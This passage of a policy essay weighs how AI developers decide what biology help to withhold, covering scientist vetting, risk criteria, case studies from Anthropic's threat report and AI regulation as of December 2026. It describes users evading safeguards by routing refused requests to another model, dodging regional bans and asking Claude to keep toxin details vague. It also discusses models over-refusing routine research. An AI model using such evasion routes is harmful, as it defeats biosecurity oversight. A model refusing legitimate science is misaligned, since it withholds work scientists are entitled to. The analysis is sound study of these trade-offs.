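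An AI company can end a user's access within seconds, while a laboratory that removes someone has to change locks and account for its samples. But a former user keeps every answer the model has already given, whereas a laboratory can get its samples back.

The pathogen programme covers only a few hundred organisations, whereas biologists all over the world might want an AI model's help, and most of their questions are much less dangerous than a vial of anthrax. A check as thorough as the FBI's would be excessive for someone designing an industrial enzyme, but it might be reasonable for the few people who want help making a virus more transmissible. The check should therefore be more thorough for applicants who want to use more dangerous capabilities.

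### A dual-use review as proof of purpose

University committees already have the expertise to judge their scientists' projects. An AI company could ask for a committee's decision as evidence of legitimate purpose instead of judging the science itself.

For most projects, however, the July 2026 policy would produce only weak evidence, because no committee examines an unchallenged negative attestation. The company would be relying on the applicant's word, although the penalties for a false attestation make it somewhat more credible.

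The evidence is much better for projects reviewed by the university committee and the federal review body, but an AI developer also has the most reason to worry about these projects. Reviewers might approve a project on the understanding that the team will avoid certain changes to a virus, and a model with relaxed safeguards might help with those changes. The developer would therefore need to know the limits of the approval as well as that the project passed.

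The university's initial analysis may also come too late. It happens just before a grant application, but a scientist may want an AI system's help months earlier, when deciding what to propose. A company that required a completed review would withhold the model during planning, when safer designs are easiest to adopt.

Biosafety committees see a wider range of ordinary laboratory work, and their approval may become easier to use as evidence. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes replacing rules for recombinant and synthetic genetic material with a policy covering all biohazards. It also proposes strengthening the committees and reducing paperwork for low-risk research. The comment period closed on 19 October. A committee's approval would show that a real laboratory is supervising a real project, but it would reveal little about the scientist's intentions because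 biosafety committees are mainly concerned with accidents.

The most practical evidence would probably be a short certificate from the institution that names the user, the project, the kinds of work covered and an expiry date. The developer could unlock only the capabilities needed for that work and ask the institution about requests outside it. The certificate should count in an applicant's favour but not be required, since many legitimate scientists have no committee that could issue one.

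### Four applicants

A virologist at an American university who is developing a Lassa fever vaccine can easily make the case for access. The university can confirm the job, a grant describes the purpose, and a committee has probably approved the laboratory work. The rest of the team is harder to verify. Students and visiting researchers do much of the work and would want the same access, but they often stay for only a year or two. The university could handle this turnover by registering each user by name and reporting departures, which is tedious but familiar work. Some team members are also foreign nationals, so export controls like those of June could give part of a laboratory access and deny it to the rest.

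Suppose three founders of a start-up are designing an enzyme to break down plastic. They work on computers and will pay a contract laboratory to make and test the enzyme. They have no federal money, no biosafety committee, and no laboratory of their own for a committee to inspect. A rule requiring a committee would reject them for a reason almost unrelated to danger. The AI developer could instead ask which laboratory will do the physical work and accept that laboratory's safety approval. If the company later wanted to work with pathogens, it could hire an outside committee, as some companies that run gene-therapy trials already do. Until then, the developer could give the founders access to protein design but not virology.

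A doctor who studies Lassa fever at a public hospital in Nigeria may be the least likely to get help despite needing it most. The hospital may have no committee that a reviewer in California would recognise, and it is unclear whether the LSVP admits anyone outside the United States. Price is less of an obstacle, because Anthropic offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026), but a subscription alone does not lift the biology restrictions.

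Nigeria's health ministry or a research funder could vouch for the doctor, and might know the hospital far better than an AI company. Requiring a partner at a university in a rich country would be easier for the company, but it would give foreign scientists a veto over local research. The company would also have to accept some risk of error, because records in some countries are hard to check. It could begin with limited access and extend it as the work progressed.

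None of the checks described so far would exclude an insider, such as a trained microbiologist with an honest employer, an approved project and a hidden plan to cause harm, because the insider's credentials are all genuine. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a respected specialist whose job gave him access to the material.

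Monitoring is more likely than vetting to catch an insider, especially if access is narrow. A request about a different organism stands out when the certificate covers one vaccine project, but not when the user has permission for all of virology. Anthropic's plan to let customers carry out human review helps here because colleagues can tell an odd request from a routine one. But that review may fail if the reviewer is the insider or a friend of the insider, so someone outside the laboratory should see at least the most serious alerts.

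An entire institution could also be dishonest. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a state could give its weapons scientists genuine university posts and have a real committee approve their cover story. This possibility is a good reason to involve a government in vetting, since intelligence agencies may have information that is missing from an application. It is also the best argument for limiting access by country, but that would also exclude legitimate users such as the Nigerian doctor.

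### Exclusion and privacy

Critics can object that verified access creates two classes of biologist. Those at large companies and well-known universities get the best model, while independent researchers, students and scientists in poorer countries get a less capable substitute. Defenders can reply that without verification nobody would get the restricted capabilities. The people left out therefore get the same answers as before, but they may still fall behind competitors with better tools. Developers might also feel less pressure to fix false alarms in the public model once their largest customers are no longer affected by them.

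The size of this problem depends partly on how quickly and fairly developers handle applications. They could publish the number they receive, the share they approve and the usual waiting time, broken down by country and type of institution. If nearly all the successful applicants came from large American companies, outsiders could at least see that and ask why.

The privacy objection is that monitoring exposes unpublished work. A drug company's requests might reveal a new target years before the company applies for a patent, and the AI developer may be working with the company's competitors. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards partly answer this objection by keeping the data in the customer's systems. Small laboratories that lack such systems, or the staff to review alerts, may have to keep letting the developer store their data for 30 days.

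Stronger privacy can make misuse harder to detect. Someone could spread a dangerous project over a year, and a reviewer who sees only the last 30 days might find nothing strange in any single month. Longer storage would help expose the pattern but would leave more unpublished research open to theft. A developer could limit the damage from a theft by keeping only the alerts longer and deleting everything else on schedule.

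The applications are sensitive too. Together they show who works on dangerous pathogens, where, and why, which would be valuable to a thief or a hostile government. An independent body could hold these records and tell the developer only which capabilities to open for each account. The developer would then know less about its users and would have to consult that body whenever a request looked suspicious.

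## Criteria for deciding what to withhold

A developer has to judge which answers are dangerous enough to restrict before it can write rules for a classifier or decide what a verified scientist may see. Eight criteria come up repeatedly: severity, added capability, availability elsewhere, specificity, intent, affiliation, defensive value and reversibility. Each is relevant but can mislead someone who relies on it alone.

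*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) examines three controversial pieces of research: the bird flu papers, a study of mousepox and the discovery of an apparently new botulinum toxin. It argues that nobody can divide biological information cleanly into safe and hazardous, because most of it has some dual use and builds on work already published. The danger also depends on who might use the information.

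### Judging the answer

Severity is the harm that would follow if the worst plausible use of an answer succeeded. For a virus, it depends on how widely the virus spreads as well as how often it kills. Lewis and colleagues cite 454 deaths among 860 confirmed human cases of H5N1 bird flu between 2003 and 2018. The 1918 flu killed only about 2.5% of the people it infected, but it spread so widely that at least 50 million died. Ranking viruses by the share of patients they kill would put the 1918 virus far below H5N1. A developer can also misjudge severity by assigning one level to a whole topic. Listing the farms that reported bird flu last year would enable far less harm than explaining how to make the same virus spread between people.

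Added capability is how much the answer would help someone who wanted to cause harm. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which a piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. That piece may be a practical technique rather than an experimental result. They also advise particular care with information that can substitute for something an attacker lacks.

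Whether information is already public is an unreliable criterion when reviewers consider each fact separately. The mutations in Fouchier's altered flu virus had all appeared in natural strains, but not all in the same one, so only the combination was new. An AI developer faces the same problem when a user splits a project into many small questions.

Information counts as available elsewhere if an attacker could get the same help from another source with similar effort. But published information can go unnoticed for years. According to RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), al-Qaeda's deputy leader began an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. The group set up a rudimentary laboratory but never carried out its plan. Lewis and colleagues add that American concern about bioterrorism had prompted the programme. That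 concern gave al-Qaeda a reason to read scientific literature that had been open to it all along.

The weight given to availability should depend on the likely attackers. Lewis and colleagues see little harm in sharing an easy discovery if the attackers are few and sophisticated, because such people probably know it already or will soon find it. When attackers are numerous and unskilled, many of them might never make even an easy discovery alone.

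Specificity is how closely an answer fits a particular organism, step or laboratory problem. Advice on one failed experiment usually helps more than a general explanation. Yet a specific question can be harmless, as with the diagnostic method that Opus 5.5 refused to explain. Automated safeguards may also react to how a request is worded instead of how dangerous it is. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 pairings of a model with the software that runs it, and found that refusals depended more on a request's wording than on the biology involved. Models refused a significant share of routine research tasks and failed to recognise many concealed threats.

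### Judging the person

Intent, meaning what the person asking plans to do with the answer, probably matters most morally and is the hardest of the eight criteria to observe. Edward You, who represented the FBI when US officials drafted the 2010 guidance on screening DNA orders, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the group asked what people were ordering and with what intent. It had more expertise on the first question and did much less on the second. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, the scientist in the Lassa vaccine case asked whether AI models could find a way to deduce a good intention. A typed statement of purpose helps little because anyone can write one.

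People can be honest but mistaken about the purpose of their work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) points out that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Even a perfect lie detector would have cleared the researchers who believed this.

A person's employer or funder is easier to check than their motive, but relying on this affiliation can lead a developer to suspect harmless people or trust dangerous ones. The US military studies infectious diseases to protect its own troops, so a link to an army is weak evidence of a weapons project. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, worked at a respected defence laboratory. Affiliation is some evidence of a person's supervision and equipment, but much weaker evidence of motive.

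### Judging the effect of withholding

Defensive value is how much the answer would help people prevent, detect or treat disease. It often comes from the same knowledge as the danger. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, scientists used protein language models to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments, as Chan and colleagues describe.

In 2001, Australian researchers seeking a way to control mouse populations reported that their altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result suggested that someone might be able to defeat the smallpox vaccine. Some experts thought the paper helped the security field by prompting work on drugs that could treat smallpox when a vaccine failed. A reviewer who considered only this defensive value would have approved publication. Lewis and colleagues think that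 arguments for disclosure may need to be stronger in this case, because a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation.

Reversibility is whether a decision can be undone. A developer can lift a refusal later but cannot recall an answer, which favours withholding in doubtful cases. The botulinum case shows that this reasoning is incomplete. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They arranged with a journal to publish their findings but withhold the genetic sequence until there was a treatment.

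That restriction limited how many groups could work on a treatment or check the claim. It looked cautious and easy to reverse, but releasing the sequence later would not have recovered the lost time. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Late secrecy does further harm, according to Lewis and colleagues, because attackers can learn from a public argument about a paper which approach the experts fear.

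### Five cases from Anthropic's threat report

The same Anthropic report, published in September 2026, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. These cases allow the criteria to be tested on real requests. Anthropic does not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, and it writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." In each case the company decided what Claude would answer and whether to close the account, and it did not always use the same criterion for both decisions.

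In May 2026, a user sought help with an application to fund gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for weeks or months. The project concerned the virus's ability to spread and to evade immunity. Anthropic's classifier blocked all the associated exchanges because of the severity of the proposed change.

The work was to take place at a military research institute, and this affiliation then helped trigger an investigation. Anthropic found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had arranged for another company's model to receive the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The project had failed the test under a different description, but Claude later gave editorial help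 with its research outputs, which described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function.

A researcher in a region that Anthropic does not serve exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu viruses adapt to mammals. Claude helped with planning, data analysis and editing, which Anthropic judged to be mostly clerical help. Anthropic says the work could help scientists recognise a natural strain with pandemic potential, but could also produce knowledge for making one. Classifiers on the company's stronger models block this kind of work, so all the exchanges took place on two of its weakest models. The deciding criterion was how much a model could add to a user's capability, since Anthropic puts lighter restrictions on models that it thinks can contribute less.

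A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox. The draft took about an hour and included the central hypothesis and the experimental design. Claude based its decision on the stated purpose, and helped because the application focused on weakening a virus. Anthropic acknowledges that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen what the project proposed to remove.

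Other accounts of this case omit that detail. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the researcher as trying to help the viruses evade immune defences. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, describes all five cases as requests for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. If careful readers can mistake the direction of an experiment for its opposite, a classifier judging it in moments will sometimes do so too.

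A scientist used Claude to build an atlas of venom components and then a system for optimising them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants. Some of the starting structures had paralytic targets, but Claude's safeguards hardly interfered.

Another scientist used Claude to redesign toxins on a computer for a national research programme that also covered a protein from a dangerous virus. The scientist told Claude to keep the identities of the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. The classifier again mostly allowed the work.

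In both the venom and toxin cases, what Claude allowed depended on how severe the possible harm was. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these were new compounds that cannot spread from person to person. The company closed the accounts because the users had evaded its regional restrictions. Nothing in the report suggests that it would have closed the venom researcher's account if the researcher had lived in Boston. The progress reports may have been vague to conceal a dangerous purpose or to protect unpublished work.

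Anthropic reports blocking the requests themselves only in the case of the chikungunya application, although *The New York Times* used the headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* and Gounder's subtitle refers to five blocked chats. In the other cases, Claude helped, sometimes for weeks, until the company found that the user was someone it had not meant to serve.

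### The experts' dispute

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the pathogens in the report are current public-health threats, and that "studying them is not suspicious on its own". He also objected to treating a military link as proof of an offensive programme. To judge whether research belonged to a weapons programme, he would look at the scientist's publications and interests, the institution, the funding, and other evidence that the country had such a programme. Outsiders cannot make that assessment from Anthropic's account.

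The users' efforts to hide are also ambiguous. Koblentz said they could reflect a wish for secrecy, which can indicate a weapons programme, or scientists' ordinary wish to use the best tools for their careers. A second expert, whom Gounder does not name, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as colleagues in the United States and Europe.

Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense who read the report before its release, said it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought it gave real-world support to fears that bad actors were covertly using AI to make pathogens. Volz's article includes both comments and a more careful one from Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence. He did not know whether anyone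 meant to weaponise the chikungunya research, but found it concerning that a military institution was doing gain-of-function work.

Weber claims more than Anthropic does. Anthropic's figures support Koblentz on affiliation. The company searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so a rule based on affiliation alone would mainly have stopped harmless work.

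Koblentz's case is weaker on the pathogens themselves. His remark about endemic diseases does not apply to the venom and toxin projects, and a disease that already circulates can still become worse. Even if everyone in the chikungunya project wanted a vaccine, making a virus spread more easily would be dangerous, and an American university proposing the same experiment for a federal grant would have to assess it under the July 2026 policy. Koblentz's objections are therefore strong reasons not to base withholding on intent and affiliation, but they hardly address severity.

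### The expected-value rule

One way to combine the criteria is to multiply probabilities by consequences. Resnik, in *Ethics of GOF Studies*, sets out the general rule as choosing the option with the greatest net expected utility, where a benefit counts as positive and a harm as negative. Applied to a biological method, the rule is to withhold it if

Δ*p* × *H* > *B*

Here Δ*p* is how much the answers would add to the yearly probability of a catastrophe, *H* is the number of deaths the catastrophe would cause, and *B* is the number of lives the answers would save each year. Among the criteria, severity is *H*, defensive value is part of *B*, and added capability, availability elsewhere, specificity and intent all affect Δ*p*.

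Suppose a catastrophe would kill 1,000,000 people, and answering a certain class of questions would save 10 lives a year. The expected deaths equal the lives saved if answering raises the annual probability of the catastrophe (Δ*p*) by 10 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. The numbers are invented, but this example shows how small an increase in probability can determine whether to withhold the answers.

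| Estimate of the added yearly probability | Expected deaths a year | Result, against 10 lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Withhold |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Break-even |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | Answer |

A pessimist who believes the first row and an optimist who believes the last will reach opposite decisions, even if they agree about everything else, including the rule. They will not learn from experience who is right, because even on the pessimist's estimate, the chance of getting through the next century without this catastrophe is about 90%. Uplift trials cannot settle the argument either, because they can measure how often novices complete a laboratory task, but not how many people want to start an epidemic or how likely one of them is to succeed.

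The decision could also go against the optimist even if almost everyone thought the optimist was right. Suppose an observer gives the optimist a 99% chance of being right and the pessimist a 1% chance. The pessimist's figure of 1 in 1,000 then adds 0.01 × 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, to the observer's overall estimate, which is enough to reach the break-even point by itself.

This arithmetic is why Lewis and colleagues advise that uncertainty about a hazard should usually make people more cautious: underestimating a catastrophe does far more harm than overestimating it. They add that information that clarifies the hazard's size is very valuable. In this example, it would have to be remarkably good, since evidence that leaves a 1% chance that the pessimist is right is not enough.

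However, the same asymmetry can favour answering. If the answers also helped scientists to detect new flu strains, and cut the yearly chance of a natural pandemic with 1,000,000 deaths by 1 in 50,000, they would add 20 expected lives a year to the benefit and triple the break-even probability. The result can therefore depend on which unlikely disaster the analyst remembers to include. Lewis and colleagues make a related point about bird flu by treating nature as one of the bad actors. Secrecy may hinder terrorists, but it also keeps knowledge from the people who watch for natural outbreaks.

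An answer's availability elsewhere favours giving it only if attackers find substitutes more easily than scientists do. If nine out of ten attackers can get the same answer from another model, withholding it prevents only a tenth of the added risk. But if nine out of ten legitimate scientists can do so too, withholding it loses only a tenth of the benefit, and the break-even point between answering and withholding stays the same. Attackers may well find substitutes more easily, since the platform in the chikungunya case switched models automatically, while a hospital might allow its staff to use only one.

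RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, written for decisions about publishing biosecurity research, uses five-point scales for probability and impact instead of exact numbers. The two ratings place a project in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. A project with a high score may continue with limits on publishing its methods or data, and RAND would stop only the most extreme projects. Reviewers have to explain their judgments in common terms, which would have helped the people who argued over the Microsoft paper. But the scales don't solve the problem of rare catastrophes, because probabilities of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000,000 would presumably both get the lowest rating.

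### The cost to medicine and biodefence

Estimates of benefit are no more reliable than estimates of risk. According to *A simple benefit assessment framework to support decisions on human pathogen research* (2024), experts have mostly judged the benefits of this research qualitatively, without estimating how many lives it would save. The benefit of an AI answer is even harder to estimate, because the answer contributes only a small part of a project that may fail for other reasons, and nobody records when a model's refusal delays a vaccine.

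Even a short delay can do serious harm, however. If a new treatment would save 1,000 lives a year, delaying it by a month would lead to about 83 deaths. Using that figure instead of the 10 lives in the example raises the break-even probability for that year to about 1 in 12,000. The Belfer Center lists faster drug discovery, better messenger-RNA design and individualised cell therapies among the civilian benefits at stake when AI is applied to biology. Most of that work is unrelated to dangerous viruses, so a narrow restriction could leave it unaffected, unlike Anthropic's original block on Fable 5.

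Biodefence researchers must study the agents that attackers might use in order to design vaccines, antitoxins and diagnostic tests, so restrictions based on a pathogen's name will affect them more than almost anyone else. The botulinum case suggests that, besides slowing their work, restrictions can make it harder to find out that a threat is not real. Officials had reason to worry about a weapon with no antidote until other laboratories could examine the toxin, and that worry turned out to be mistaken. An AI system that refuses to discuss a reported threat could cause the same problem.

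When an AI tool refuses a question and passes it to a weaker model, the weaker model is least able to make up for the refusal on long design projects. A capable model would also help an attacker most on these projects, so a developer cannot assume that the questions where refusal most harms legitimate users are the safest to answer.

### Alternatives to adding everything up

A narrower approach would apply precaution only to catastrophic outcomes. The developer would withhold help with work that could plausibly cause a pandemic, even if the probability looked low, and would answer other questions much as a textbook does. Reviewers would not have to estimate tiny probabilities for every toxin and soil bacterium. This approach would also have allowed the venom project, whose products could not spread from person to person.

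The main weakness of a precautionary rule against sharing information that could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe is that "plausibly" is too loose. With enough imagination, someone can connect most of virology to a pandemic, and the rule then becomes a ban on the subject. The rule also contradicts itself when withholding information could contribute to a catastrophe, as it might with flu surveillance. It works best with a short list of dangerous capabilities and a requirement to describe a credible route from the answer to the harm.

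*BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models refuse biological requests, argues for targeted withholding. It describes two common approaches, one refusing broad categories of biology and the other allowing much more but failing to restrict some highly misusable information. A targeted rule could be stricter than the permissive approach on a few subjects and allow far more than broad refusal on the rest. However, someone has to draw detailed boundaries and keep them up to date.

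A presumption of openness places the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold information. American policy has treated fundamental research this way since 1985, and Lewis and colleagues note that Germany protects freedom of research in its constitution. The presumption gives researchers some protection against restrictions that grow a little each year because no official wants to be blamed for an attack. But proof of danger may come only after the information has spread, so the presumption suits answers that add little to what textbooks already contain better than it suits the release of an open-weight model.

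Some reasons for openness also do not depend on consequences. *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem* observes that a policymaker might decline to censor a paper out of respect for freedom of speech, regardless of how people would have used the information. An adequate account of the problem should allow for such reasons. They apply most clearly to governments that silence scientists. A company that declines to have its product write a protocol is not silencing anyone, but the free-speech argument becomes stronger if a few companies come to control most scientists' access to knowledge.

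Lu and Lewis (2025), in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, criticise the dual-use framing. They argue that it encourages policymakers to compare total risk with total benefit, and then to reduce the worst risks while losing as little benefit as possible, without asking how to create more. Lu and Lewis want governments to fund neglected work such as new antibiotics and treatments for very rare diseases, to provide standard tests of what models can do, and to look for uses of AI whose benefits could come sooner. They also want the public to help decide which trade-offs are acceptable.

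The criticism identifies a gap in the expected-value rule. The rule counts 10 lives saved the same way whether the patients have many other treatments or have Lassa fever, a disease in which drug companies have little reason to invest. The proposals by Lu and Lewis could reduce the trade-off, because a government that paid for standard tests and neglected research could recover some of the benefits lost to restrictions. They would not remove it, because a developer would still have to decide whether to answer a virologist's next question, even if the government funded antibiotic research.

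### Accidents as well as misuse

All the calculations so far have assumed that an attacker causes the catastrophe. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from August 2026, argues that policymakers have focused too much on deliberate misuse. Laboratory accidents already happen in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes, and AI could cause more of them by letting more people attempt more ambitious experiments. GovAI is particularly concerned about "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, who mean no harm but work with dangerous materials at the edge of normal safety rules or outside them.

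Including accidents can change the decision. Suppose that answering a class of questions adds a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly chance of a deliberate catastrophe and a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of an accidental one, with 1,000,000 deaths in either case. Misuse accounts for one expected death a year, far below the 10 lives saved. Accidents add another 20, so the rule now favours withholding. Good intentions do not reduce the risk of accidents. In the bird flu case, Anthropic mentioned possible serious laboratory accidents, and that concern would remain even if Koblentz's most innocent explanation were correct.

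Accident risk should affect withholding mainly where an escaped organism could spread through a population. GovAI describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually less serious than deliberate misuse. A spill that makes one technician ill calls for better training and gives an AI company little reason to refuse a question.

Refusals can also cause accidents. A scientist who cannot get an answer may go ahead with a worse method, or may never learn that a planned change is dangerous. The Australian government supported publishing the mousepox result largely because another group might otherwise have made a similar change to a contagious virus without considering what it could do. A sensible rule would therefore treat advice on containment, protective equipment and early warning signs differently from advice on making an organism more dangerous, even when both concern the same virus.

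GovAI's main proposal is to require users to show competence before they can access AI models with sufficiently high-risk biological capabilities, through a biosafety certificate or an equivalent assurance. It also proposes a central register of incidents and near misses involving AI and biology, and containment standards for automated laboratories, including rules for when an experiment must stop for review. Insurers, investors and funders would also take biosafety standards into account.

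A certificate, like a biosafety committee's approval, would provide little evidence of motive, so it is better suited to preventing accidents than misuse. Requiring one could also exclude the laboratories that most need help. A hospital may lack a certified safety cabinet because it cannot afford one, and refusing its scientists advice will not make their work safer.

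## Who should decide what is withheld

People who agree on every criterion for withholding can still disagree about a particular answer, because a small difference in estimated probability can reverse the decision. Someone has to decide, and for most biology questions people ask AI systems, that is the company that runs the system. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have so far done more to make these companies explain their decisions than to take the decisions away from them.

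### The law in December 2026

A duty to assess requires a company to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and usually to publish or report what it finds. A power to dictate lets an official tell the company which answers to withhold, or stop it from releasing the model. A company could fully meet a duty to assess and still release a model that gives dangerous answers.

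The European Union's AI Act comes closest to combining the two. Companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate those models and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties began in August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The office can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Act also allows the Commission to restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The AI Omnibus, a recent package of amendments, postponed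 other parts of the Act but not the duties for general-purpose models (National Law Review).

The Act does not list the biological answers that a model must withhold. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice agree to assess a set of risks that includes biological weapons, but they define their own thresholds for acceptable risk. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, citing legal uncertainties and measures that it thought went far beyond the Act (ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*). Meta must still obey the Act. The AI Office could therefore tell a company that its biology safeguards are too weak, but the company would normally decide what its classifier blocks. The office has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to know how closely it will examine biology. Most biological design tools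 probably fall outside these duties, because they are not general-purpose models and the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

California's law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. Catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A hobbyist's accident with a virus would not obviously count, because the definition refers to weapons.

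The law also excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This makes availability elsewhere, one of the criteria for withholding, a legal test. Because such models do not count as sources, a company cannot excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot would have given it too.

The advocacy group ARI complains in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law lets a developer identify a catastrophic risk without having to mitigate it. This is mostly right, but the framework the law requires must describe how the developer applies safeguards, and the developer must then follow that description. If a developer promises in its framework to use a biology classifier for models above some threshold, switching the classifier off could break the law. The developer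 can, however, rewrite the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). Developers can already register, and the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The amending bill, printed in January, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk (New York State Senate, 2026). It gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

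The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment removed this prohibition before it took effect but kept a duty to assess risk. A proposed second act would give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, require audits by state-licensed auditors, and potentially limit companies' computing resources, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

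The federal government relies on voluntary measures. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created the 30-day channel for showing models to the government before release. The order selects models by their cyber capabilities and states that the relevant section authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance (Federal Register, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "police yourselves". Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*,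 writes that the accord leaves companies largely free to decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Duty to assess biological risk | Power to dictate what a model withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office can enforce it | Yes, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Partial, since officials can require safeguards or restrict a model |
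| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Yes, for companies that sign the safety chapter | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, by the company's own method | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes, by the company's own method | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | In effect, but voluntary for developers | None, since it concerns cybersecurity | None |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Voluntary commitment only | None |

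### Whether Inglesby's statement still holds

After Anthropic disclosed its five biology cases in September 2026, Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised the company for catching and publishing them. He added that its efforts were voluntary and that no federal policy required developers to have their frontier or biological models assessed for dangerous vulnerabilities or for biological risks to national security. Gounder quotes the statement in full.

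The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on 16 November, reports that there is still no federal law establishing broad regulatory powers over AI. The accord, which came after Inglesby's statement, is voluntary. A federal policy of 5 November requires recipients of life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that screen orders and customers. Its duties fall on those suppliers and customers, not necessarily on the companies that develop AI models. The July policy on high-risk research does not regulate most purely computational work.

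State law is a partial exception for frontier models, since California requires the largest developers to publish assessments. The exception hardly extends to biological AI models, because California's law and the New York bill both cover only models designed for generality. A developer could therefore release a powerful genome-design tool without either state requiring an assessment of it.

The federal government also has not settled what an assessment should look for. In 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that no government guidance identified which biological risks were most important to evaluate. Public statements show the effects. Panjabi reports that Bill Gates told Americans AI had crossed a threshold for bio-attack capability in 2026. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that in August a RAND report's lead author had said that,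 luckily, most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. The two may have meant different thresholds, and no public body has defined one by which to judge their claims.

### Prior restraint and the hydrogen bomb

An American law that listed biological information AI tools may not provide would face a constitutional obstacle, because courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, meaning a government order that blocks publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order.

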